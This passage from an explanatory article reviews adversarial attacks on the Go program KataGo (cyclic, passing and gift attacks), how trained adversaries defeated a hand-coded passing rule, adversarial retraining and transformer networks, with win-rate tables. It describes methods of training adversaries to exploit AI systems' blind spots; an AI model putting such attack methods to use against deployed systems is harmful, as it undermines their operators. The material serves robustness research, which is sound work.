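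More search helped KataGo much less against the cyclic attack than against the passing attack. With the rule off, the cyclic adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. At ten million visits, KataGo's decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture on average, so it would have to look much further ahead to avoid this trap than the passing one. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits to find a saving move in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, but it chose a losing move in all five.

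An attacker does not need access to the program they want to beat. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that someone else ran online. The adversary itself won 6.1% of its games against another strong program, Leela Zero, without training against it.

The comparison covers only one rule about one action, so a full decision tree might have done better. Nobody wrote a rule for cyclic groups or attacked a Go program made only of rules. KataGo always saw the true board, so the experiment provides no evidence about false readings. The test was still demanding because the cyclic adversary trained against the rule it had to get around.

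### A weakness that the rule created

The rule also created a new weakness that attackers could exploit. In a position called a *seki*, neither player can safely move, because whoever plays first lets the other capture stones. The right choice is to pass, but the rule may forbid it.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which KataGo, playing Black, has already won unless it makes a serious mistake. At 128 visits, the unprotected program passes and wins by 8.5 points. The protected program has to play in the seki, loses its stones there and is then 25.5 points behind.

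They discovered this by training another adversary against the protected program, starting from an early KataGo network instead of random weights. This adversary consistently set up seki positions to win, but it lost to the version of KataGo without the rule. The example car has a similar problem if its rule forces it to brake with a lorry close behind. A designer could add an exception to the passing rule, but the program would need a reliable way to recognise a seki, and an attacker could look for mistakes in that test too.

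### Learned defences

The cyclic weakness is harder to describe in a rule, so KataGo's developers tried to remove it through training. From December 2022, about 0.08% of the games KataGo played against itself started from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original cyclic adversary no longer won against a new version at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against that version at 4,096 visits.

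Tseng and colleagues tested later versions and two other defences. The first defence had nine rounds, in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. In each case, they trained new adversaries against the finished defence.

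| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

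After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries but not the final one, which favoured a smaller group inside the ring. A person would find this new version of the attack about as easy to defend against as the old one. The passing attack never came back in this way, and Wang and colleagues checked that the cyclic adversary won no games with it. This is the best argument in these experiments for a fixed rule, because a rule covers every position that meets its condition, whereas KataGo's training did not carry over reliably even to close variants of the same attack.

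The passing rule also reduced ordinary playing strength less than the nine rounds did. KataGo after nine rounds won only 34% of its games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, while the program with the passing rule won 46% against the same program without it at 2,048 visits.

The *gift attack* shows why it matters whether a fixed rule controls the action or only informs the network. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back but can't, because Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position. KataGo's network already received a hand-coded input that marked such forbidden moves, yet it still gave the stones away. The passing rule was stronger because it removed the bad move regardless of the network's output. Hand-coded inputs can still work well. KataGo uses one to calculate the outcome of *ladders*,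 long chases across the board that networks often misjudge, and Wang and colleagues report that this solved the problem.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, and they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In their arms race, however, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. The difficulty of finding attacks would also slow down a designer writing a new rule for each weakness, because somebody has to find the weakness first.

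### Newer networks

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. They tested it on 24 openings that already contained a cyclic group, with 30 games for each. The cyclic adversary won 23.91% of these games, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional network trained on the same human games. But they used the existing adversary rather than training a new one against the mixed network. KataGo's retrained versions had also done well against the old adversary, until researchers trained new adversaries against them.

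In September 2026, the KataGo project reported that its official training run was going well with new transformer models. The attacks described here all targeted earlier networks, so the results do not show how vulnerable the new models are. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained lost 2.5% of its games at 512 visits even to the original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks. Changing the type of network alone is therefore unlikely to remove the weakness.
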